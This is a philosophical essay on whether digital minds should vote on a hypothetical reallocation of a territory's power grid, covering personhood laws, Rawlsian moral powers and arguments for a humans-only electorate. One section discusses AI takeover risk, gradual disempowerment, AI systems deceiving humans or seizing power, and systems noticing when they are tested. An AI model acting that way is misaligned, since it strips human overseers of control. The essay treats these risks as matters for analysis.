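Suppose a law cuts a digital mind's energy supply by nine tenths. Whether the mind is subject to this law depends partly on how the legislature words it. If the law orders the grid operator to turn down the supply, it imposes a legal duty on the operator but not on the mind, even though the mind loses most of its energy. Valentini describes coercion as forcing someone to act by threatening sanctions, and nobody has threatened the mind. Abizadeh's account also covers direct force that takes away someone's options, so it could include a mind that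 had projects of its own.

The legislature could instead order the mind itself to use less energy, and pause it for a month if it disobeys. If the mind is a legal person, this order gives it a legal duty to comply as well as coercing it. The table is based on the assumption that the mind can make and pursue plans.

| How the law cuts the supply | Coerced? | Legally obliged? | Addressed by a claim to authority? |
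|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the grid operator or the mind's owner to cut it | Only if direct force counts | No | No |
| Orders the mind to use less; the mind can follow rules but has no idea of legitimacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orders the mind to use less; the mind can also judge whether a law is legitimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It makes more sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole governs a digital mind than whether a single order binds it. Otherwise, a legislature could exclude digital minds by addressing every order to the people who run the servers. The same method would exclude humans. A law telling the grid operator to cut off every household in the territory wouldn't oblige any householder to do anything, yet few people would conclude that householders had no right to vote on it. They have that right because the territory's legal system as a whole governs them.

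Reading "bound" as "coerced" best fits a mind whose power supply someone else controls, but this reading is also the least stable. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg object that a legal system might exist without coercion. They also repeat Goodin's complaint that how much a law coerces people depends on how it affects them, so the principle becomes the all-affected principle again. Valentini similarly argues that threats bend people's wills while other effects reduce their options, but both can damage autonomy. A digital mind that loses power is no freer if the cause is a drought than if it is a statute. Abizadeh replied in 2021 that only those who are subject to legal requirements as well as coercion should have a vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think this gives up the claim that coercion is enough.

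### Whether being bound by a law earns a vote

Valentini doubts that any version of the principle works in general. If a stranger insists on entering your flat, the police may force him out, even though he had no say in your decision to keep him out. Opponents of the reallocation could make the same argument about digital minds that want power from the territory's grid. But that argument, like the comparison with Nozick's suitors, assumes that the energy already belongs to the humans.

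Her next example is a teacher, who has authority over pupils without letting them vote on the exam. This is a weaker counterexample to the principle, because the teacher's authority covers a small part of the pupils' lives and they will outgrow it. A digital mind on the territory's servers may have no other grid to move to and may never outgrow the territory's authority.

Valentini's stronger objection concerns what a vote achieves. Supporters often argue that taking part preserves the autonomy of people whom the law coerces. Like the argument from self-government for the all-affected principle, this is hard to apply to people who are outvoted. Valentini thinks participation is more likely to express people's equal status and give them a sense of ownership of the decision than to preserve their autonomy. Those benefits may still matter a great deal to digital minds, whose status many humans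 dispute. But her view also suggests that a vote is only part of what a state owes the people it rules.

Valentini also describes her own exclusion from the 2016 referendum on whether the UK should leave the European Union. As an Italian living in the UK, she had been subject to British law for years without feeling aggrieved that she couldn't vote in national elections. The referendum felt different. Her explanation is that she had moved there on the understanding that she would have the guarantees of EU citizenship, and the British were now changing the terms without her. (She admits that this is arguable, since each member state had the right to leave.)

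Existing digital minds could have a similar complaint if they were promised steady power when they were started up and a humans-only vote then broke that promise. So could humans who settled in the territory expecting to be able to heat their homes.

### What a mind needs in order to be subject to law

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argued in 2022 that only agents can be subject to law, and that the kind of agent required depends on how "subject to law" is read. On Goodin's reading, a mind must be a legal person, which means that the legal system recognises it as having rights or duties. A legal system can give this status to almost anything, and those of India and New Zealand have given it to rivers.

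A stricter reading adds the capacity to comply, because nobody can have an obligation they are unable to meet. This excludes rivers. Beckman's reading also requires the capacity to recognise the law's authority as legitimate. Most people refrain from both murder and jumping off high buildings, so the two patterns look similar from outside. But people who refrain from murder because the law forbids it treat the law as a reason in itself, whereas they avoid jumping only because it is dangerous. An agent that could see laws only as dangers to avoid wouldn't be under their authority in Beckman's sense.

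The result of the reallocation vote could depend on which of these conditions applies. The earlier mixture had 60 million advanced optimisers that feel nothing, 27 million minds that can suffer but can't deliberate, and 3 million conscious emulations. If the law made them all legal persons, all 90 million could vote under Goodin's reading, and the proposal would pass. Requiring the capacity to comply would exclude the 27 million, but the proposal would still pass. If the optimisers could follow laws but couldn't judge their legitimacy, then of these minds only the emulations could vote under Beckman's reading, and the proposal would fail.

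In 2022, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubted that the AI of the time could comply with the full range of laws. They cited a study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law, in which conflicting rules and vague terms made compliance difficult. They expected later systems to manage it. They were less hopeful about AI recognising legitimate authority, which they thought required sophisticated moral reasoning. They knew of no AI capable of that and were uncertain whether any ever would be.

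Their remarks about moral reasoning are now out of date. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) write in *Artificial Persons* that leading language models can explain the major systems of moral and political philosophy well enough to pass a graduate exam. The models can also identify what matters morally in an unfamiliar case, and they do so more consistently than typical human subjects when the case is reworded. But *Artificial Persons* also cites work by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning fell below human level when the morally important features of a case weren't clear. Vague laws could cause similar problems for the models.

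A model can also reason well about a rule without following it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find current models "deeply inconstant" and don't think anyone yet knows how to turn the models' moral understanding into wise action. The main obstacle for current systems therefore seems to be unreliable conduct rather than a lack of understanding.

Fluent moral reasoning doesn't show that a system believes in the law's authority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest looking at what the system does when it would benefit from breaking the rules. Researchers could place the same system in the majority and then in the minority in a simulated democratic procedure, and check whether it accepts the result both times. They couldn't control such an experiment as closely with a human citizen, but a sophisticated system might notice that it was being tested.

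Passing this test would be good evidence of loyalty, but a mind could pass without ever asking whether the law deserved its loyalty. A company might deliberately build minds that obey every law and cannot question any of them. On Beckman's reading, these minds would have no claim to vote, though a human anarchist would, because she can consider whether the state is legitimate and decide that it isn't. Excluding such minds is a weakness of his reading, since a government could mistreat perfectly obedient subjects more easily than any others.

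### Whether lawmakers could exclude digital minds by denying them personhood

Legislatures and courts decide who is a legal person. If the right to vote depends on legal personhood, a human legislature can exclude digital minds by denying them that status, and they will have had no part in the decision. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg accept that, on Goodin's reading, membership of the demos would depend on accidental features of the legal system. Their 2022 examples pointed towards inclusion. Saudi Arabia had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, and in 2017 the European Parliament had urged the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for sophisticated AI.

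Some American states have since moved in the opposite direction. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it isn't conscious, or do something related. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota's legislators removed a ban from their bill and enacted only a general definition of "person".

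The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, lakes or the weather. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, so the ban covers duties as well as rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional.

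The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare every AI system non-sentient and deny it any form of legal personhood. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* describes a bill, HB 469, that would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies and would make humans liable for any harm the systems cause. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have barred AI from holding any legal rights or responsibilities, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's SB 837 excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

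| State | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | General definition of "person" enacted in 2023, without a ban |
| Utah | Ban in force since May 1, 2024; court challenge filed in 2025 |
| Tennessee | Senate (26 to 6) and House (93 to 2) passed SB 837 in April 2026; accounts differ on whether it became law |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
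| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Bills listed as pending in June 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Legislators considered AB 959 in 2026; not enacted |

The figures for Oklahoma and the list of pending bills come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In late June it still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, more than two months after both chambers had passed it, so other entries may be out of date. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee among four states that have passed such measures.

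*Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* gives these legislators' main motives as religious belief, keeping humans accountable for harm, and protecting children. They don't seem to have been thinking about elections, but on Goodin's reading, a ban like Utah's would still leave digital minds with no claim to vote on the law, because they couldn't have legal obligations and so wouldn't be subject to it.

The personhood condition looks like a mistake, at least when the legislature is free to decide who meets it. The condition has some logic, because a state that gives digital minds no duties can't fine or prosecute them. But it can still rule them through their owners, by ordering the owners to slow them down, retrain them or delete them. American slave law went further, treating enslaved people as property while also punishing them for crimes. Hardly anyone now thinks that denying them legal rights made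 it democratic to exclude them. If democracy answers to those it rules, that should include those it rules through their owners.

One possible repair is to look at how the state treats digital minds rather than at what its statutes call them. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. A state that ordered digital minds to save energy and punished those that didn't would have given them duties, and so made them legal persons. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties. A legislature could then impose some of the duties on digital minds while withholding most of the rights, so they would have to obey its laws without having a say in them.

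But legal personhood isn't enough for a vote under either theory. Corporations and municipalities are already legal persons, and Liebman mentions that ships are too. The sponsor of Utah's law said it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although corporations kept their personhood. We need a standard independent of the legislature to object when it wrongly leaves someone out.

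### Howells-Whitaker and Lazar on artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take such a standard from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people with different religions and philosophies could share, so he avoided contested claims about souls or the nature of the mind. He thought people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

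According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, neither power requires sentience. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive skills. They think Rawls drew a distinction between acting from a principle and merely acting in line with it because a society is fragile if its members cooperate only while it suits them. Its members need a disposition to keep to fair terms when the balance of power changes. A system that felt nothing could have that disposition, although acting from a principle seems more likely to need an inner life than understanding or applying one.

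A stronger objection to their argument about the second power is that a system without feelings might not benefit from achieving the goals it describes as its own, just as a spreadsheet isn't better off when it calculates a profit than when it calculates a loss. They answer that many human conceptions of the good don't mention feelings either. For example, an artist might care about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness. According to some theories of well-being, achievements or satisfied desires can benefit someone who feels nothing, and under Rawls's approach, the state must not assume that those theories are false.

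They also object to testing for sentience. No human can prove that she is sentient, and requiring citizens to undergo an examination of their inner lives before voting would insult them. They think this would be no less insulting to other beings that appear to have both moral powers.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that the all-subjected principle should cover only political patients, because only patients have the interest in freedom that the principle protects. In their view, agency alone isn't enough, because a machine that could reason morally but had no experiences would lack that interest.

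The appeal to neutrality doesn't settle this disagreement, because Rawls asked citizens not to impose their contested doctrines on one another, and the dispute is over whether a system without feelings is a fellow citizen. Neither answer has neutral effects. If the 60 million optimisers in the reallocation vote had both moral powers, including them could leave the humans without heating, and excluding them could wrong 60 million persons. The objection to tests is stronger, because a sentient digital mind might never be able to prove its sentience to a determined sceptic.

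Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current AI system has the two powers, or that they will emerge on their own. They expect that developers would have to design a system to have them, and that it would need lasting memory and commitments. So on their account, bans like Utah's don't yet exclude any persons. If artificial persons did exist, a ban could deny them legal rights but couldn't cancel their claim to respect, because legislatures don't create that claim.

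The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026. The declaration calls for AI never to receive legal personhood and for developers not to design systems that would deserve it. The second demand is easier to defend than the first, because a territory that never built artificial persons would have none to disenfranchise. If it built them and then denied them standing, it would itself have created the injustice.

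Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons: adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, abandoning his account, extending existing rights to artificial persons unchanged, or working out afresh what humans and artificial persons owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last. Artificial persons might be able to copy themselves, merge, restore earlier versions and survive indefinitely. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power and vulnerable to one another, which gives each a reason to accept fair terms. Artificial persons might not need human cooperation in the way humans do.

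Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that, by Rawls's criterion, artificial persons would be entitled to full political enfranchisement. But they point out that "one person, one vote" assumes we can count persons, and they don't say how many votes a system that copies itself should have. Their argument supports giving artificial persons some standing in the reallocation decision, but it doesn't establish that all 63 million optimisers and emulations should vote in the same referendum as the humans, even if all of them had both moral powers.

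They also ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, with relations between them governed by principles like those Rawls proposed for separate peoples. Each group could then hold its own elections. But if both depended on the same power grid, they would still have to agree on how to divide its output, and a referendum of humans alone would let one group set the terms for both.

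## The case for a vote of humans only

Someone can accept that some digital minds have interests and that the territory's laws bind them, and still think that only the 10 million humans should vote on the reallocation. She might appeal to political membership, loyalty to one's own kind, safety, or doubt about which systems have interests. These arguments have different weaknesses, and they don't all support the same exclusion.

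### Membership of a political community

Miller thinks no single principle, such as the all-affected principle, can settle who votes. He would also ask which groups could run a democracy well together. Joining an electorate doesn't necessarily help the newcomers. If they are a minority, they may lose every vote, and the majority may harden its position when they challenge it.

Miller judges possible electorates by two values, political equality and solidarity. Political equality requires that members have, as far as possible, an equal opportunity to influence decisions. The losers of a single vote usually have no effect on its result, but over a series of votes each person can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, unless the same majority wins every time. Miller therefore favours electorates whose members have overlapping and interconnected interests, so that no fixed majority forms.

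In an electorate of 10 million humans and 90 million digital minds, even if all the humans agreed, they would need the support of more than 40 million digital minds, about 44% of them, to win a vote. If digital minds usually agreed with one another about energy, wages and taxes, humans would have hardly any influence on those decisions.

Miller values solidarity for practical reasons. People obey laws they voted against partly out of respect for fellow members, whom they expect to do the same, and a democracy can't rely mainly on force. People who feel solidarity are also reluctant to impose policies that others would find unacceptable. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory: why the demos should be bounded by the state*, describes solidarity as mutual concern, in which people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. She suggests that it might come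 from a shared history, culture or set of values. Humans and digital minds might share little of this. (Song concludes that the demos should follow the borders of the state. That wouldn't obviously exclude digital minds, since the servers are inside the borders too.)

Shulman and Bostrom raise a problem for any argument of this kind. Most states give most of their aid to their own members, and justifying this presumably requires a principle that people may favour those closely integrated into their communities. But digital minds might work as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and humans could then have closer social ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

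A defender of the humans-only vote can reply that contact does not guarantee concern. A family might rely on a digital assistant every day without caring what happens to it, and the assistant's warmth might be a product feature rather than a sign of concern. This is a fair point about some digital minds, but it is awkward for humans to make if they are the ones who lack concern, because they would be using their own indifference to digital minds as a reason to exclude them. Designers might also be able to build digital minds that care about humans more reliably than humans care about each other.

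Miller notes that some theorists think almost any group can develop solidarity by cooperating politically over time, while others think its members need a shared identity first. If solidarity does come from cooperation, excluding digital minds from politics on the grounds that they and humans lack solidarity would prevent it from developing.

Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and Its Kin*, also objects to the idea of a people that exists before politics. Nationalists and democrats both justify political power as the collective self-rule of the people over whom it is exercised. Abizadeh argues that if they assume a bounded people from the start, they can't explain both what makes power legitimate and where the people's boundaries lie. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, replies that this argument makes legitimacy an undesirably open-ended question. He thinks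 a state can settle its democratic legitimacy by reference only to its own citizens.

If Rodin is right, the territory may not need to satisfy digital minds that its government is legitimate, as long as they aren't citizens. The humans' government would then have a recognised right to act. But this would leave open whether the humans were right to withhold citizenship from minds that had lived under their laws for years.

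Miller's account also limits what a humans-only electorate could decide. Ideally, he says, a group decides matters that are legitimately its own, for an area that only its members inhabit. When a group falls short of this ideal, it can narrow its agenda instead of admitting more voters. Oxford's city council, for example, decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and this limit need not make it undemocratic.

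The humans could therefore keep their own elections for human schools and hospitals but not vote on how to divide the shared grid. Miller accepts that some rules can be legitimate without a vote, such as international rules that states negotiate. So the membership argument reasonably supports two electorates with an agreement between them, but it doesn't show that one electorate may set the other's share.

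### Loyalty to one's own kind

Parents favour their own children, and most people don't see this as denying that other children matter. Perhaps humans are entitled to favour humans in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom, citing the philosopher Bernard Williams, describe a view on which a community or species may privilege its own members over outsiders who have equal moral status and are equally deserving. States already seem to act on a similar view when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more.

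The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason, at least from a human point of view, to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being. Once such beings existed, their claims to scarce resources could override those of humans. This argument is about whether to create such beings. It might persuade a human to vote against creating more digital minds, but it is not a reason to take the vote away from minds that are already running.

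People have also used loyalty to their own kind to defend oppression. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Song recounts a similar dispute in democratic theory. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that every people must be left to define itself. If a society thought that race or sex affected fitness to vote, others might disapprove, but he thought they shouldn't call it undemocratic. Dahl replied that the American South was undemocratic in relation to the Black people it excluded. He added that on Schumpeter's view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

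Dahl seems clearly right, so a humans-only electorate needs a better defence than the fact that humans have always defined the electorate this way. One possible defence is that digital minds really are different, so the comparison with race and sex fails. Shulman and Bostrom partly agree. They say some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and that treating such a mind differently from a human needn't be objectionable.

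This defence doesn't work for emulations, which closely resemble human minds. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle on which an emulation that works just as a human mind does, and has the same experiences, has the same moral status, whatever it is made of. They endorse a matching principle for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. They also point out that a difference can strengthen a claim. If a mind needs energy more than a human does, that difference is hardly a reason to give it less.

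Giving digital minds the vote could make humans a small minority of the electorate, which didn't happen to men when women won the vote. But white South Africans under apartheid were less than a fifth of the population and also feared what the majority would do with the vote. Few people now think that their fear justified excluding the majority. One important difference is that somebody could manufacture more digital minds before an election. That is a good reason to be careful about how votes are counted, but it doesn't depend on loyalty to humans.

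Loyalty might also entitle a human voter to put human needs first when she casts her ballot, but it doesn't seem to justify denying digital minds a ballot. A teacher may spend her wages on her own child, but she may not favour the child when she marks the class's exams. Deciding who gets a ballot is more like marking exams than spending wages. Favouring fellow citizens is also easier to justify because most foreigners have governments of their own to look after them, whereas digital minds on the territory's servers may have none.

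Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans had great power relative to digital minds, some contractarian theories, which base fair terms on what the parties would agree to, might entitle humans to a correspondingly large share of resources. But they warn that basing claims on bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right". Humans would also be unwise to rely on such claims, because their share would shrink as digital minds became more powerful.

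### The risk of a takeover

People can support a humans-only vote on safety grounds without thinking that humans matter more than digital minds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that giving AI systems more freedoms could make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the systems would start with more power. It might also speed up "gradual disempowerment", in which humans voluntarily hand over more and more of government, the economy and culture to AI systems until people have little influence left.

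The best reason to delay giving digital minds the vote is probably that granting it would be harder to reverse than withholding it. If digital minds made up 90% of the electorate, they could change the constitution lawfully, without needing to seize control, and humans who regretted letting them vote would be too few to reverse the decision. Humans could correct a wrongful exclusion by admitting digital minds later.

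But exclusion can also become hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have an incentive to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny that they are sentient whether or not they are. They compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, bred for fast growth and with no say in their situation. A territory that had relied on cheap digital labour for decades might have few digital minds that asked for the vote and few humans who wanted to offer it.

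Excluding digital minds from the vote might also make a takeover more likely, because a mind with no lawful way to get more energy has more to gain from getting it unlawfully. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that digital people with more freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less incentive to deceive humans or try to seize power.

Digital minds could have other freedoms without the vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for giving them rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans, but warn that some other rights could ease a takeover by giving them more legitimate power. Granting the economic rights and withholding the political ones is a sensible compromise while little is known about how digital minds would behave. But it is less secure than it looks, because a legislature that answers only to humans could take the property away, and digital minds would know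 this.

Experts disagree about how far efforts to make AI safe for humans conflict with efforts to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked survey participants to rate whether the two would mostly conflict (1) or mostly help each other (7). The median answer was 4, which stood for neutral or uncertain, and the mean was 4.3.

Some of the danger in letting digital minds vote comes from humans who could control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a regime could make the loyalty of AI supporters much more permanent than that of human ones, for example by replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a loyal model. In the reallocation vote, just over 4 million digital votes are enough to change the result, so a company could decide it by building that many obedient minds. This is a strong reason to deny votes to minds whose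 makers control how they vote, but a much weaker one for minds that can and do disagree with their makers.

Keeping a system off the electoral roll would also only stop it from gaining power lawfully, and a system able to take over by force wouldn't need a vote. A blanket ban would exclude many minds that posed no danger. The safety argument is most persuasive for decisions that would give digital minds lasting control over humans, such as changes to the constitution or command of the armed forces. The reallocation vote is probably one of them, since whoever has most of the energy will have considerable power over everyone else.

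### Doubt about which systems have interests

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing or agreeing on whether those systems are sentient. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that any claim that an AI is or isn't conscious should rest only on scientific evidence, and concludes that agnosticism is the only position this principle allows.

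Specialists are divided over conscious AI. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, lists prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if possible at all, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. He also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, with figures of 25% for conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that societies are likely to enter a period of confusion and deep disagreement rather than agree on an answer.

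*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends giving priority to human welfare while this uncertainty lasts. People respond to sophisticated behaviour as if there were a mind behind it, whether or not there is one. If a state then protected AI systems as conscious, stepping in when they harmed people could become legally and ethically difficult. Applied to the reallocation vote, the argument puts humans first because we know they suffer in cold houses but don't know whether anything on the servers suffers.

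The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the humans let 90 million systems vote and none of them can feel anything, ten million people will lose most of their energy, and only those who use the systems' work will gain. If the humans instead exclude 90 million conscious minds, those minds will go on living as they do now. Excluding them seems the smaller mistake if they now live decently, but it could easily be the larger one if they are now in distress.

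A small probability can still matter when the numbers are this large. If there is a one in nine chance that all 90 million systems are conscious, the expected number of conscious minds among them is 10 million, the same as the number of humans. So doubt can't justify ignoring digital minds. It can at most justify requiring some standard of evidence before a system gets a vote, and people who argue from doubt should say what that standard is.

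Supporters of a humans-only vote also can't apply doubt only to claims that AI systems are conscious. Evidence that doesn't show a system is conscious may not show that it isn't, either. The principle in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* therefore counts against laws that declare every AI system non-sentient, as Missouri's bill would.

### Whether humans may settle the doubt themselves

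If humans decide how much evidence is enough, their decision affects their own energy supply. Caviola and Saad's survey gives some idea of how they might decide. It was conducted in February and March 2025 with 67 participants: 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. For the questions about public opinion, participants assumed that somebody creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, then forecast what adult human citizens would believe ten years later in countries where digital minds existed.

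| Share of citizens who will believe that | Median forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% | 20.1 points | 51 |
| Digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% | 23.8 points | 50 |
| Digital minds should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% | 32.3% | 23.1 points | 50 |

These are forecasts of public opinion by a small group, and participants disagreed a good deal. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The figures also don't measure support for voting rights in particular. Still, only a tenth of participants expected most citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds.

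If the forecasts of 60% and 30% were both right, at least 30% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist but not that they should have civil rights. Those citizens would need some reason other than the argument from doubt. And since the survey's questions assumed that digital minds did exist, the 40% who disbelieved in them would be wrong.

Participants suggested that people might get this wrong because societies often ignore or minimise a group's welfare when acknowledging it would be inconvenient, as with animals and oppressed human populations. Someone who believes that any digital mind would have rights, but has an economic interest in using AI systems that have none, might conclude that her systems aren't digital minds. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or suffer in total. On a scale where 1 meant a strong underestimate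 and 4 meant roughly accurate, their median answer was 2.

Digital minds would also have a stake in these decisions, so a committee of digital minds would be no more impartial than a committee of humans. Their testimony might also be unreliable. The survey's median forecasts were that 14% of socially interactive AI systems would falsely and systematically claim to have experiences, and that 11.5% of digital minds would falsely deny having them. The committee might therefore include members that have no experiences.

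A judge normally can't hear a case in which she has a financial interest, but common-law courts make an exception when every available judge has the same interest, since otherwise nobody could decide the case. The US Supreme Court relied on this exception in 1980 to decide a dispute about federal judges' pay. Humans could make the same argument about digital minds. Somebody has to decide which systems may vote, and at first humans are the only beings whose standing nobody disputes.

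Necessity is a good argument for letting humans make the first decision, but not for letting them decide who counts as a mind in the same referendum that divides the energy, or for making their answer final. They could set the standard of evidence for that question years before any particular vote, when fewer of them would know what they stood to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that agreements to share power are easier to reach before anyone knows who will end up with it.

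In the Google DeepMind paper *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) consider how a society could handle lasting disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious. They think continuing public deliberation must be central. It might reveal an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a policy while still disagreeing about consciousness, or produce compromises that give every party something. They admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and think it needs mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope".

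A resident who thinks the AI systems on a server are conscious might want the grid operator to give notice before cutting power to it, so that the systems can be spared. Another resident who finds the idea of conscious AI absurd might want the same notice to protect a hospital that uses those systems. Such agreement could prevent some serious mistakes even while residents disagree about whether the systems are conscious.

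An overlapping consensus on the reallocation itself would be harder to reach, because energy that goes to the servers can't also heat houses. Humans who disagree about AI consciousness might also reach a compromise that suits all of them but gives digital minds nothing. A promise to leave no party empty-handed wouldn't prevent this unless someone treated digital minds as a party.

### How long an exclusion could last and what it could cover

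Of these considerations, only loyalty could support excluding digital minds permanently, because a digital mind will never become a biological human. The others support exclusion only under certain circumstances. But loyalty is also the least convincing reason for restricting who can vote.

| Reason for excluding digital minds | How long it could apply | Which decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No shared political community | Until the two groups could work as one electorate | Those that concern only humans |
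| Loyalty to humans | Permanently | Any, if the argument works |
| Risk of a takeover | Until there is good evidence that the minds are trustworthy | Those that would give digital minds lasting control over humans |
| Doubt about their interests | Until a system meets a reasonable standard of evidence | Any, but only for the systems in doubt |

In practice, a temporary exclusion could last forever. Humans can always ask for more evidence that a system is safe or conscious, and the people asking may benefit from the delay. A legislature that meant the exclusion to be temporary could say in advance what evidence would end it and set a date for reviewing that evidence. Without a commitment like this, digital minds would have little reason to believe the exclusion was temporary.

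Some of the four reasons may also apply to a particular mind while others don't. For example, an emulation of a woman who lived in the territory all her life, and whose children still live there and talk to her every evening, has closer ties to the community than many of its human voters. She may be no more dangerous than her children, and whether humans' loyalty to their own kind excludes her depends on whether she is still one of them. The main reason left for excluding her is doubt about whether an emulation is conscious. All four reasons might apply to an unfamiliar system built last month.

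Letting the easiest cases vote wouldn't necessarily change the result, since the reallocation still fails if the 3 million emulations are the only digital minds that vote. The humans could then say they had excluded only systems that raised serious doubts or posed serious dangers, which would be easier to defend than a rule that nobody on a server may vote.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

So far the dispute has been about energy that humans already have, but far more energy and materials may be available in space. Earth intercepts only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, the Moon and other planets. They think that industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. No human owns these resources now, which raises the question of whether humans alone may vote on how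 to divide them.

The appeal to membership doesn't help much here. A community may have a good claim to run its own schools and hospitals, but an asteroid isn't part of its common life. In Miller's terms, a territory that voted to take the asteroid would extend both the reach of its decisions and the list of issues it claimed to decide, and would need to justify doing so.

Loyalty is no better as a basis for ownership. The teacher in the earlier example may spend her wages on her child because the wages are hers. If she and a stranger find something that neither of them owns, her love for her child may explain why she wants it, but the stranger has no reason to accept that love as a claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have stronger moral claims to natural resources than humans do if they would benefit far more from those resources.

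Safety does matter for unowned resources, because whoever got them first could become very powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which grew from a regional power in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. A country or company that took resources in space could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone. But humans could do this too, so the danger is a reason to restrain every claimant rather than to let humans divide everything before digital minds can object.

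Until humans know which digital minds have interests, they also shouldn't make allocations that nobody could later correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first allocation of them could last indefinitely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several temporary limits on claiming resources in space. States could ban such claims outright or require UN approval for them. The limits could also take effect only when a condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System would require a high degree of international consensus. Only humans would take part in these decisions at first, but a temporary ban would preserve the resources that digital minds might later share, whereas a human vote to divide the resources could leave none for them.

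Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to give nearly everything to digital minds and a tiny share to humans is also easier to accept for resources in space than for the territory's grid. On the grid, more energy for digital minds means less for people who already depend on it. In space, humans could become much richer while receiving only a small part of the resources, without giving up the energy that heats their homes.

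## Whether minds that do not yet exist can belong to the electorate

The minds that would run on the servers in the reallocation vote may not exist by polling day. They couldn't vote, yet the result could determine how they live, or whether they live at all. *Three Challenges for Long-Term Decision-Making in Democracies* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) calls this the problem of temporal boundaries. It counts our own future selves among the beings who can't take part in decisions that will affect them, so the territory's humans have a mild version of the problem too. For example, a woman of 30 who votes to give up her heating is also deciding for herself at 70.

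Theorists have studied this problem almost entirely for future humans. Their arguments apply differently to expected minds, which will start running whatever the voters decide, than to conditional minds, which will run only if the proposal passes.

### Minds that will exist whatever the voters decide

Suppose the hardware for all 90 million minds will be ready in March and the territory votes in January. If the proposal passes, the minds will run continuously. If it fails, they will have enough power to run one day in ten. A mind that starts in March has as much at stake in January's vote as one that started in December, so it would be arbitrary to listen to one and ignore the other.

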